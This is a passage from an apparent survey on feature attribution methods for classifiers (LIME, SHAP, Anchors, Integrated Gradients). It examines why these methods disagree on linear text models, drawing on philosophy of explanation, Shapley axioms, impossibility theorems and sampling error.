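1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

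Many comparisons on text would stop at the first step, because LIME usually explains the probability, linear SHAP the log-odds and Anchors the decision. Sarpong and Commey class Anchors as a boundary case because it produces no scores, so one can use their steps to identify how it differs from SHAP but not to put the two on a common scale.

A logistic regression makes the third step easy because exact answers are available. It also makes the fourth step decisive. If two methods use the same output, features, value function and baseline, their formulas give the same result for a linear score, so any remaining mismatch is a fault in sampling, settings or code.

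Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions to make such checks possible. Under it, researchers would report the choices above, random seeds, sample sizes, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that might apply. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on a baseline as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one.

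### Explanations as answers

Long before methods for explaining classifiers existed, philosophers argued about how many correct explanations there can be. Van Fraassen (1980) writes in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, "An explanation is an answer to a why-question." In his theory, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, a contrast class of alternatives that might have occurred, and a relevance relation that determines what kind of reason counts.

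The contrast in a question can change its answer. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the example of why Adam ate the apple. One version of the question is why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" may be a good answer to some versions but not to others.

Van Fraassen illustrates relevance with a tower and its shadow. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. In his story, the owner built the tower to that height so that its shadow would reach a terrace, so the shadow explains the height. The physics is the same in both cases, but one question is about a physical cause and the other is about a purpose.

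The explanation methods fit this scheme fairly well. LIME contrasts a document with versions that lack some of its words, and SHAP contrasts it with an average document. Both treat a word as relevant if it changes the output, while Anchors treats words as relevant if keeping them preserves the decision. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) applies the theory directly to AI. It proposes that users first specify the relevance relation they want, and that designers then build a method to match it or show that none is feasible.

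Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, distinguishes a correct explanation from a good one. If a child asks why his brother has Down's syndrome and a researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosomes, the explanation is correct but not good, because the child cannot understand it. Theories of explanation that leave out the audience tend to favor monism, the position that there is only one true explanation, while those that include it tend to favor pluralism, which Kim prefers for AI.

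Monism is most persuasive for a logistic regression, where all three answers about the restaurant review follow from one list of counts, weights and rarity factors. A monist can say that this calculation is the explanation and that the methods give different consequences of it. A pluralist can accept this and add that people rarely want the whole calculation, which may involve hundreds of words. The two sides then agree about the facts but disagree about whether a partial report counts as an explanation. They disagree more sharply about SHAP with an average baseline, because its scores also depend on documents that the calculation never uses.

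In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) shifts the goal from explanation to understanding. Scientists often understand things through models that are not literally true, and a subway map helps passengers even though it distorts distances. He argues that an approximation of an opaque model can likewise be "true enough" for a purpose, but it must be as faithful as possible and its limits must be made clear. Páez does not follow van Fraassen, whose theory he thinks lacks any objectivity.

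He limits his argument for tolerating false explanations to models so opaque that a true account of a single decision is out of reach, which excludes simple classifiers. For a logistic regression, the true account is available, so an inaccurate explanation needs some other justification, such as being much easier to read.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, take pluralism further. They sort methods by whether the methods' inventors assumed that a true explanation exists and that people can know it. They place LIME in a realist group and Integrated Gradients in a "postmodern" one, the latter because it explains an input only relative to another input. They warn that validating a method from one group by the standards of another may be meaningless.

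That warning is hard to defend for a linear score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and LIME both return each word's contribution. Their numbers are the same, and anyone can check them against the same weights, even though the inventors' philosophical assumptions may differ.

### Whether a method can still fail

If each method answers its own question, it might seem that no method can give a wrong answer. *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (Salmon and Kitcher, 1997) raises this objection against van Fraassen's theory. It argues that without limits on what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything, and that the old problems of explanation return once he adds such limits. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) replies that Salmon and Kitcher misunderstand the role of context in the theory. Naik and Turán acknowledge that the theory does not specify what may serve as a relevance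 relation.

The objection is weaker for classifiers, because a precise question about a known model has an answer that does not depend on the method. If someone asks which single deletion would reverse the decision on the restaurant review, "one of the three uses of 'good'" is a false answer. SHAP's low score on the Spambase emails is a failure in the same sense, since SHAP's own formula implies a score near 1.

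Anchors can also miss its own target. Watson and colleagues requested a precision of at least 0.9 for 100 credit decisions, and 14 of the anchors fell short. Each of those 14 is a wrong answer to the question Anchors is meant to address. But they are only mild evidence against the method, because its default settings allow a failure rate of up to 10%, and 14% is not far above that.

Kim worries that if an explanation only has to serve its audience, a deceptive one that wins a doctor's trust might count as good. To prevent this, he proposes a test of understanding with three conditions: the audience must be able to answer relevant what-if questions, the explanation must be reasonably accurate, and the correct answers must not be due to luck.

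This test shows that correct explanations of the restaurant review's classification can be incomplete. A reader who knows only that "good" contributed most might wrongly expect the decision to change if one "good" were deleted. A reader who sees the anchor "superb, good" can tell that deleting "slow" would leave the decision positive, but not what deleting "superb" would do. The full list of contributions, with the intercept and the word counts, is enough to predict the effect of any of these deletions.

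The more serious difficulty is that a method may answer a question nobody asked. Shapley values, for example, give a word's average effect over every order of revealing the words, which few people want to know. Watson and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers relied on their own ideas of what Shapley values mean because they had no standard way to turn them into statements about a model. An explanation that correctly answers the method's question can therefore be a wrong answer to the reader's question.

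Mothilal and colleagues used a hospital dataset with more than 200 features to explain a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted. LIME ranked the patients' main complaints first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and DiCE, a counterfactual method, favoured information from triage. A hospital worried about discrimination could draw opposite conclusions from SHAP and LIME. Calling all three correct would not help the hospital unless someone had first established what it needed to know and which method, if any, could provide that information.

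## The view that feature importance has no settled meaning

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that most attribution methods answer a clear question, as pluralists assume they do. Researchers present LIME and SHAP as ways to find which features are important for a prediction, but "important" may be too vague to measure with a number. If so, the methods disagree because nobody has decided what they should measure.

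### Explanations as statistics

A statistic reduces something large to a few numbers, as the mean reduces a list of incomes to one. Bordt and colleagues similarly define a statistic of a function as a rule that takes a model f, a distribution of inputs D and one input x, and returns a short list of numbers. LIME and SHAP fit this definition, but so do a classifier's error rate and the slope of its output at x. A rule that returned the third decimal place of the classifier's score would also fit, so not every statistic is an explanation.

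Bordt and colleagues argue that a usable statistic also needs an interpretation, meaning that it formalises an intuitive concept and that the link between the concept and the formula is clear. An error rate has an interpretation because a low rate means the classifier will probably label the next document correctly. People misread even statistics that have an interpretation. They often mistake a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if a hypothesis is true, for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect more errors with statistics that have no interpretation. For example, people may take a score of zero for a protected attribute as proof that a classifier is fair.

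An intuitive concept is informal, so nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures it, but two kinds of argument come close. In a convergence argument, people formalise the concept in different ways and the definitions turn out to be equivalent. This happened with computability in the 1930s, when Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions all defined the same set of functions. A derivation argument starts from properties that any formalisation should have and shows that only one candidate has them all. Cox's theorem, for instance, derives the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of belief.

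Attribution methods fail the convergence test because they give very different scores for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all formalise the same concept.

That conclusion is sound, but it does not make the scores meaningless. The mean and the median of a list of incomes also differ, and Bordt and colleagues regard both as useful statistics with well-understood limits. On a linear score, LIME's 2.4 and SHAP's 0.8 for "pain" in the patient's message both have an interpretation in their sense, because LIME measures the effect of deleting the word and SHAP compares the word's count with the average. The scores are misleading only when a reader takes them as measures of "importance".

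### Why Anchors is exempt

Bordt and colleagues exempt two methods from their criticism. Counterfactual explanations formalise the question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. Anchors formalise the idea that similar inputs should receive the same label. It is clear which questions each method cannot answer. An anchor, for example, covers only one region of the possible inputs.

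On this view, LIME and Anchors can pick out different words and both be correct. For the patient's message, LIME ranked "pain" first and Anchors returned "chest". The anchor means that the message remains urgent in at least 95% of the altered copies that keep "chest", which anyone can check. LIME's ranking doesn't contradict that claim. The anchor can't show that LIME is wrong either, because it doesn't identify the word that adds most to the score.

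The exemption is open to doubt, however, because "similar" also needs a definition. "Chest" ranks above "pain" only because the Anchors software deletes each occurrence of a word separately. Two people who accept the same intuitive idea can therefore get different anchors. An advantage of Anchors is that its users can state precisely what the 95% refers to.

### The Shapley uniqueness theorem

SHAP's defenders rely on an argument by derivation. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a team's earnings satisfies four axioms:

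- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Dummy: a member who never changes the earnings receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two members who always add the same amount receive equal shares.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each member's shares are added too.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. It starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group receive zero by the dummy axiom, and members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its shares too.

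If deletion removes all occurrences of a word, the patient's message stays urgent as long as it keeps "pain" or "chest". As a game, the decision is 1 for "pain" plus 1 for "chest", minus 1 when both are present. Symmetry divides the −1 equally between the two words, so each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and "refill" gets zero. The linear score is a sum of one-word games worth 2.4, 2.0 and −0.5, so there is no joint term to divide and symmetry isn't needed.

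Symmetry is needed in general to single out Shapley values, although Lundberg and Lee left it out of their three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A model multiplies three features, each of which equals 1 in the input being explained but is almost always 0 in other inputs. If we always reveal the features in the same order, the last one gets nearly all the credit, because the expected product stays near zero until that feature is revealed. This method has all three properties, yet Shapley values give each feature about a third of the credit. A later proof, in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), includes a restricted form of symmetry among its premises. Leaving out symmetry makes no difference for a linear score with independent words, since every order gives the same result.

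*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. Its alternative drops the symmetry axiom, which lets it consider only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

### Several Shapley values for one prediction

The more serious objection is that the theorem applies to games, and a classifier becomes a game only once someone decides what the model outputs when only some of the words are "present". Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result loses its meaning because there are different ways to decide this. In the patient's message, "pain" ranks first if we treat unrevealed words as missing, but "chest" ranks first if we give them their average counts. Both sets of scores are Shapley values, and each satisfies all four axioms for its own game, so the theorem cannot determine which word should rank first.

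With conditional SHAP, which updates the expected counts of the other words, the axioms can fail for the model even though they still hold for the game. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

Rare values make this worse. If none of a patient's values occurs anywhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the patient and therefore the prediction. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score when averaged over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give body mass index and sex identical scores, although the model ignores sex. The same can happen with rescaled TF-IDF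 values, because few documents share exactly the same value for a word. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional scores also depend on what counts as a feature. Suppose the clinic's software adds two tags to a message whenever "chest" occurs, and the classifier gives both tags a coefficient of zero. If the words are otherwise independent, conditional SHAP divides the 1.8 for "chest" equally among the word and its two tags. Each gets 0.6, so "pain" now ranks first with 0.8, although the classifier's score for every message is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one included a duplicate of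 a sensitive feature.

They call the choice between the conditional and the interventional version a catch-22, since the interventional one evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. The name "SHAP" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm assumes independent features and so approximates the interventional version.

The difficulty remains even when scores are calculated exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions, exact Shapley values give zero to a relevant feature and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. A milder version of this problem occurs with a linear score, where SHAP gives "pain" zero when its count matches the clinic's average.

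Sundararajan and Najmi repair the theorem by fixing a baseline and adding axioms about the model itself. One requires that a feature's units and zero point not affect its attribution. This deals with the earlier body temperature example, because the baseline is converted along with the reading.

Their remaining axioms still allow more than one method. One set leads to Shapley values with a baseline, and a slightly different set leads to Integrated Gradients. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. The two methods agree on a linear score, but the user still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. A lender explaining a refusal could use the applicant's own age in the baseline, so that only features the applicant can change receive a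 score.

### Attribution from first principles

For a linear model, the argument by derivation comes close to succeeding. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine methods with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline, a feature that never affects the model gets zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. On a linear text model, these properties force the score of word j to be

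λ_j × (φ_j − φ′_j),

where φ′_j is the word's TF-IDF value in the baseline. The proof is short. A model that uses only one word must give that word the whole difference from the baseline, and a linear score is a sum of such models.

LIME's scores for the patient's message follow this formula with an empty message as the baseline, and SHAP's use an average message. The axioms rule out bare coefficients, which don't add up to the right total. The axioms also require a baseline. If a classifier gives every message a score of 1, no word affects the result, so every word's importance score must be zero. But without a baseline, the importance scores would have to add up to 1.

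For a smooth curved model, the formula uses the slope in place of λ_j and leaves a remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder by a quantity proportional to the model's maximum curvature, which is zero for a linear model.

They regard these axioms as too restrictive and keep only the one about sums, together with a continuity condition. Their own construction starts with a model that outputs 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it. The user decides what score each feature gets for such a box. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, so this decision determines the scores for all the others:

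φ_j(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{j,x}(y).

A feature's score is a weighted total of the model's outputs. The measure μ gives the weights, and choosing an attribution method means choosing μ.

This framework allows more than one answer for linear models. One choice of μ fixes a word at its value in the document and averages the output over the other words. For the patient's message, it gives 1.4 for "pain", 2.4 for "chest" and 0.3 for "refill", which are the SHAP values plus the average score of 0.6. "Refill" gets a positive score even though it counts against urgency. Another choice returns the model's coefficients if the model has no intercept. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call this a natural attribution, although the usual axioms exclude it. They also list an axiom from earlier work under which a linear model's global attributions must equal its squared coefficients. So even people who start from linear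 models because the answer seems obvious disagree about what the answer is.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask a narrower question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which is whether a feature's score shows how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. For example, would raising the feature raise the output, and does the output depend on it at all?

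Their main theorem has conditions on both the method and the model. The method must be complete, so that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that show the behaviour in question near the input and match any chosen piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this last condition.

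Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. The theorem states that for any test the user could devise,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the test's worst-case probability of detecting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case probability of detecting the second. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

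An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input has the value 1 and the baseline contains the values 0 and 3 equally often. Two models both output 0 at 0, 2 at 1, and 1 at 3. Completeness gives the feature a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in both models. The score depends only on the outputs at those three points, so it is the same even if one model's output is rising at 1 and the other's is falling.

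A separate result covers curved models that are too simple for the theorem, of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope with probability between 25% and 50%. The proof uses a baseline distribution where the average of x is zero and the average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. For example, if f(x) = x² − x and the average of x² is 0.75, the attribution at x = 1 is −0.75, although the function is rising there.

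The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On some of the tabular tasks, gradients and a version of LIME that adds noise did much better. The main theorem doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. People sometimes mistake it for proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable axioms. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), for example, write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both properties. Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility, in which "complete" means that a ranking orders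 every feature. When features are strongly correlated, no such ranking can both reflect each model and stay the same when the model is retrained. That result concerns retraining, so it doesn't explain why two methods disagree about a single trained logistic regression.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't explain it either. If the user knows that the model is linear, the class of possible models is not rich, because the model's behaviour near the input determines its behaviour everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues state that all the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. A SHAP user can recover a word's weight by dividing its score by the difference between its count and the average count. For "chest" this gives 1.8 / 0.9 = 2.0, the correct weight per occurrence. The calculation fails only when a word occurs exactly as often as average, because its score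 is then zero whatever its weight. The sign of a score alone can also mislead, as with the negative SHAP value for a single "pain".

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) provides a positive counterpart by proving that conditional SHAP passes every test of this kind if and only if the possible models contain no feature interactions. Its definition of an interaction includes overlapping information between correlated features, so a linear score meets this condition when its words are independent but may not when they are correlated.

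Instead of attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In their example, a user wants to know whether small changes to ten features can noticeably alter a model's output. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For the patient's message, eight evaluations cover every deletion of whole words.

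## How much of the disagreement on simple models is error

Even if "importance" has several meanings, each method has its own target, and on a linear classifier we can check whether an explanation meets it. LIME's target is the coefficients its regression would produce from an unlimited number of altered copies of the text. SHAP's is the Shapley values for a chosen baseline, and Anchors' is the shortest set of words with a precision of at least 0.95. An explanation is an error if it misses its own method's target. An explanation that meets its target may still mislead people because the target itself is flawed.

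By this standard, LIME and Anchors do make errors on simple models, but much of their disagreement has other causes.

### Words that Anchors adds or drops

Lopardo and colleagues prove that Anchors never includes a word the classifier ignores if it checks every possible anchor and uses each one's exact precision. Such a word doesn't affect precision, so leaving it out gives a shorter anchor that is just as precise. The standard software has no such guarantee. In one test, the researchers gave "indie" a coefficient of zero in a logistic regression and ran Anchors 100 times on the same review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, though not in a large share of the runs.

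This is a clear error, because a shorter anchor would have been enough. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the software's fast search causes it. Sampling can cause the same error if, by chance, an anchor seems to fall just short of 0.95 and the same anchor with "indie" added seems to reach it.

More copies reduce this risk. For a text of b words and n copies per anchor, all the estimated precisions are within δ of the true values with a probability of at least

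1 − 2^(b+1) × e^(−2nδ²).

Lopardo and colleagues also prove that an exhaustive search finds the right anchor if these estimates are accurate to within about 0.0125 and no other anchor of the same length comes close. For an 11-word review, the average length in their restaurant data, the formula requires about 36,000 copies per anchor for a 95% chance of that accuracy. This is a worst-case figure, so far fewer copies may be enough in practice.

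They also compared the standard software with an exhaustive search. The two always returned the same anchors for classifiers that check for a single word and for small decision trees. For logistic regressions, the average Jaccard similarity between their anchors was 0.90 on restaurant reviews and 0.71 on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. The standard software's faster search therefore changes some explanations, especially of long texts. Exhaustive search avoids this but is slow, and the comparison took half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp.

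The earlier classifier that requires both "very" and "good" shows a different kind of problem. If "very" occurs m times, the anchor "good" has a precision of 1 − 2^(−m), so Anchors returns both words at four occurrences and drops "very" at five. Both times, it correctly returns the shortest anchor with precision above its target of 0.95. Sampling more perturbed copies of the second review would only make it drop "very" more consistently.

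The fault is in the target, which depends on settings unrelated to the model. With a threshold of 0.99, "very" would drop out of the anchor when it occurs seven times in the text instead of five. If Anchors deleted all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, "good" alone would have a precision of 0.5 however many times "very" occurred, and the anchor would always contain both words.

When a model requires several words, an anchor's precision is the product of 1 − 2^(−m) over the required words it leaves out, where m is the number of times each word occurs. Whether the anchor includes one word can therefore depend on how often another occurs. Suppose a model requires three words, one of which occurs once and the other two five times each. An anchor without the two frequent words has a precision of 0.938, so Anchors has to keep one of them. If either occurs a sixth time, the precision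 rises to 0.954 and Anchors leaves both out. A reader could easily conclude that the model doesn't use them.

### Copies and bandwidth in LIME

LIME also estimates its results from random copies. When Mardaoui and Garreau used only 50 copies to explain a linear model, the coefficients varied widely from run to run. With 5,000 copies (the default) or 8,000, they stayed close to the theoretical values.

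The formal guarantee is much less reassuring. If the classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, bringing LIME's coefficients within ε of their target with probability 1 − η takes a number of copies proportional to

d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²,

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. For 29 distinct words and the default bandwidth of 0.25, the first two factors alone multiply to more than 10⁸².

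This guarantee is too loose to show much about LIME's actual accuracy. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their proof overstates the effect of text length, and they saw no loss of accuracy on a longer review. Sampling error also seems small for the most important words, since LIME scored 0.94 to 0.96 in the earlier comparison with the top contributors.

Sampling error becomes serious when nearly all the copies have tiny weights. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) studied this for images, where LIME removes segments of a picture instead of words. In the version it analysed, with 20 segments and a bandwidth of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its segments has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost no copies count, so LIME's penalty on large coefficients pushes the scores towards zero. In one example, two runs of 16,384 copies each gave explanations with a Jaccard similarity below 0.4.

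LIME's text version uses a different formula for the weights. At the default bandwidth, a copy that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, but at a bandwidth of 0.05 that weight falls below one ten-millionth. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's coefficients at this bandwidth were smaller than their theory predicted, and they name the penalty as a possible cause. Gaudel and colleagues (2022) report an extreme case in *s-LIME*, where they applied LIME's tabular version to a classifier trained on wine data. When they reduced the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, every coefficient became zero.

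Two methods reduce sampling error without changing what LIME measures. Tan and colleagues draw distant copies less often instead of giving them low weights, which leads to the same explanation with far fewer copies. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs.

The choice of bandwidth, by contrast, changes the target. Mardaoui and Garreau give an example in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

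A coefficient can change sign in this way even without sampling error. For example, a text might contain two words, "superb" and "fine", with equal TF-IDF values before rescaling to unit length. The linear model has coefficients of 1 for "superb" and 0.2 for "fine", and no intercept.

| Words left | Score |
|---|---|
| superb, fine | 0.85 |
| superb | 1.00 |
| fine | 0.20 |
| none | 0 |

Deleting "fine" from the full text raises the score by 0.15, because rescaling increases the value of "superb". If "superb" is deleted first, deleting "fine" lowers the score by 0.20. Suppose LIME draws all four versions of the text equally often. With a very wide bandwidth, it gives "fine" a coefficient of +0.02, the average of the two effects. At the default bandwidth, the empty text has a weight of only 0.0003, so the coefficient is −0.15.

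Both coefficients are correct for their bandwidths. The negative one is more useful to someone who wants to know what happens when they delete a word from the original text. Without rescaling, the bandwidth would not change the explanation of a linear score.

### Many anchors for one confident prediction

In their full comparison, Lopardo and colleagues also tested the standard software against the predicted ranking, λ_j × v_j, on Yelp reviews and at a second level of confidence. The figures are average Jaccard similarities over ten runs on each review that the model classified as positive.

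| Reviews | All | Probability below 0.85 | Probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| IMDB films | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The software follows the ranking less closely when the model is confident, because many anchors are then precise enough. An invented review of ten different words shows how such ties arise. The words have weights from 0.55 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, and the model's intercept is −1. The score is therefore 6.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999.

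Any two of these words are enough to keep the score above zero. If the anchor is one of them, the decision changes only when all nine others disappear, which has a probability of 1/512. All ten one-word anchors therefore have the same precision, 0.998, so precision does not favor the word with the largest weight. Even a word with zero weight would qualify as an anchor, with a precision of 0.989.

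Now suppose the intercept is −7.1, so the score is 0.65 and the probability is 0.66. Deleting any single word reverses the decision, unless it is one of the two with the smallest weights. Deleting both of those also reverses it. An anchor needs nine of the ten words to reach 0.95, and the word it leaves out must be one of those two. Lopardo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gradually lowered the intercepts of trained classifiers. The anchors grew longer, and new words entered in the predicted order.

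Low similarity on confident predictions is therefore weak evidence of error, since the software may be returning one of many anchors that meet its target. Lopardo and Garreau also note that the shortest anchor need not be unique. Users see a single anchor and may assume that its words matter more than the others, although a second run could highlight a different word.

Part of the rise in similarity is automatic, because two anchors that each cover most of a review must share words. In the invented review, any two nine-word anchors share at least eight words. This effect may matter for the short restaurant reviews, but it can hardly explain the rise from 0.35 to 0.80 on Yelp.

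Ties may not be the whole explanation on restaurant reviews either. The standard software and the exhaustive search had a similarity of 0.90 there, which would be unlikely if both chose at random among many tied anchors. The normal approximation behind the predicted ranking is less reliable for short texts and is another possible cause.

Lopardo and Garreau scored Anchors against the words' contributions, which also depend on word counts, and got averages of 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. Scoring Anchors against its own ranking raises these averages by only 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, respectively. A small gain is expected on restaurant reviews because most words there occur only once, so the two rankings nearly coincide.

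Word counts seem to have been a minor cause of the original mismatch, because Anchors still scores only about a third on the longer reviews when judged by its own ranking. Their exact contribution is unclear from this comparison, because the figures come from separate experiments and the gains are small compared with the variation between reviews.

### Differences that exact calculation leaves

Some disagreements would remain even if every method worked perfectly. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies interactions and statistical dependence between features as two causes of such disagreement between feature attribution methods.

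Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. There are three ways to credit a feature for its interactions:

- The **pure effect** measures what the feature does alone, starting with no features present, and leaves interactions out.
- The **Shapley value** divides each interaction equally among the features involved.
- The **full effect** measures what removing the feature from the complete input does, and includes all of its interactions.

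Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods treat missing features the same way, any difference in their scores for a feature comes entirely from interactions. They also prove that if two methods credit interactions the same way, but one uses the marginal distribution and the other the conditional, the difference comes from the gap between those distributions, which disappears when the features are independent.

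Their example is the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄.

X₁ varies around zero, and X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₄ equals X₃ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. For an input where X₁ is 2 and the other features are 1, the interaction between X₁ and X₂ contributes 6 to the output. The pure effect of X₁ is 0, because X₂ is as likely to reverse X₁'s influence as to preserve it. The Shapley value of X₁ is 3, and its full effect is 6.

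X₄ has no interactions, but it depends on X₃. Its pure effect is 2 under the marginal approach and 2.76 under the conditional one. The extra 0.76 is the expected value of X₃ given only that X₄ is 1.

GRANITE divides the data into regions to reduce these disagreements. Among inputs where X₂ is 1, the model's first term is 3X₁, so all three ways of crediting X₁ give 6. Among inputs where X₃ is 1, X₄ provides no new information about X₃, and the marginal and conditional effects are equal.

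However, restricting the data also changes the comparison. The average of X₄ is 0 overall but 1 among inputs where X₃ is 1, so among those inputs an X₄ of 1 has an effect of 0 instead of 2 or 2.76. The methods now agree because they measure only how this input differs from others with the same X₃.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on three types of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how much disagreement between local explanations remained after successive rounds of splitting, with ranges across the three models.

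| Comparison | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Marginal and conditional effects | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

One useful split separated working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour, from other days, when they peaked in the afternoon. The researchers chose the regions on training data and measured disagreement on separate test data, so the improvement did not come only from fitting regions to chance patterns. They acknowledge that gradual effects may require many regions, which makes the explanations harder to read. They tested only tabular data.

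For a linear text classifier, interactions depend on which output the methods explain. Here are the three effects for the clinic's urgent message about chest pain, with deleted words counting as missing:

| Word and output | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain, score | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| chest, score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| pain, probability | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| chest, probability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

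All three ways of crediting a word agree for the score, which has no interactions between words, but they differ for the probability because the sigmoid creates interactions.

LIME and SHAP ranked the words of this message differently because they used different baselines, not because of interactions or dependence. Herbinger and colleagues' definition of disagreement covers differences in baseline, but their theorem about dependence compares only marginal and conditional approaches. Their claim that explanations are consistent when features neither interact nor depend on each other therefore holds only if the methods also use the same baseline.

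Exact calculation can also give credit to a feature that has no effect on the prediction being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for SHAP with models that switch between linear formulas. Suppose the clinic's classifier gives "rash" a weight of 2, but only in messages that also contain "child". A fifth of all messages contain "child", and the average count of "rash" is 0.1. A patient's message mentions "rash" once and does not mention "child", so deleting "rash" would not change its score.

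SHAP nevertheless gives "rash" a positive value. If we reveal its count before the count of "child", the expected score rises by 0.2 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.36. If we reveal it afterwards, the expected score doesn't change, so the SHAP value, which is the average over the two orders, is 0.18.

More samples would not remove this credit. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local method should give such a feature zero, and they report a similar problem with LIME. But 0.18 is the correct value for SHAP's target, so they are objecting to the target itself. LIME's text version, though, would return zero for "rash" here because it never adds "child" to a message. An ordinary logistic regression has no such switch, so its score does not have this problem when the words are independent.

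### A test for sorting disagreements

These results suggest a simpler test than Sarpong and Commey's protocol. A researcher first runs each method with many more copies and, where possible, a more thorough search. If the disagreement disappears, it was estimation error. If it remains, the researcher gives the methods the same output, baseline, treatment of correlated words and way of deleting words, and uses the same bandwidth when comparing runs of LIME.

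| Disagreement | What removes it |
|---|---|
| LIME's scores vary between runs | more copies |
| Anchors includes a word the model ignores, although a shorter anchor would do | more copies and a more thorough search |
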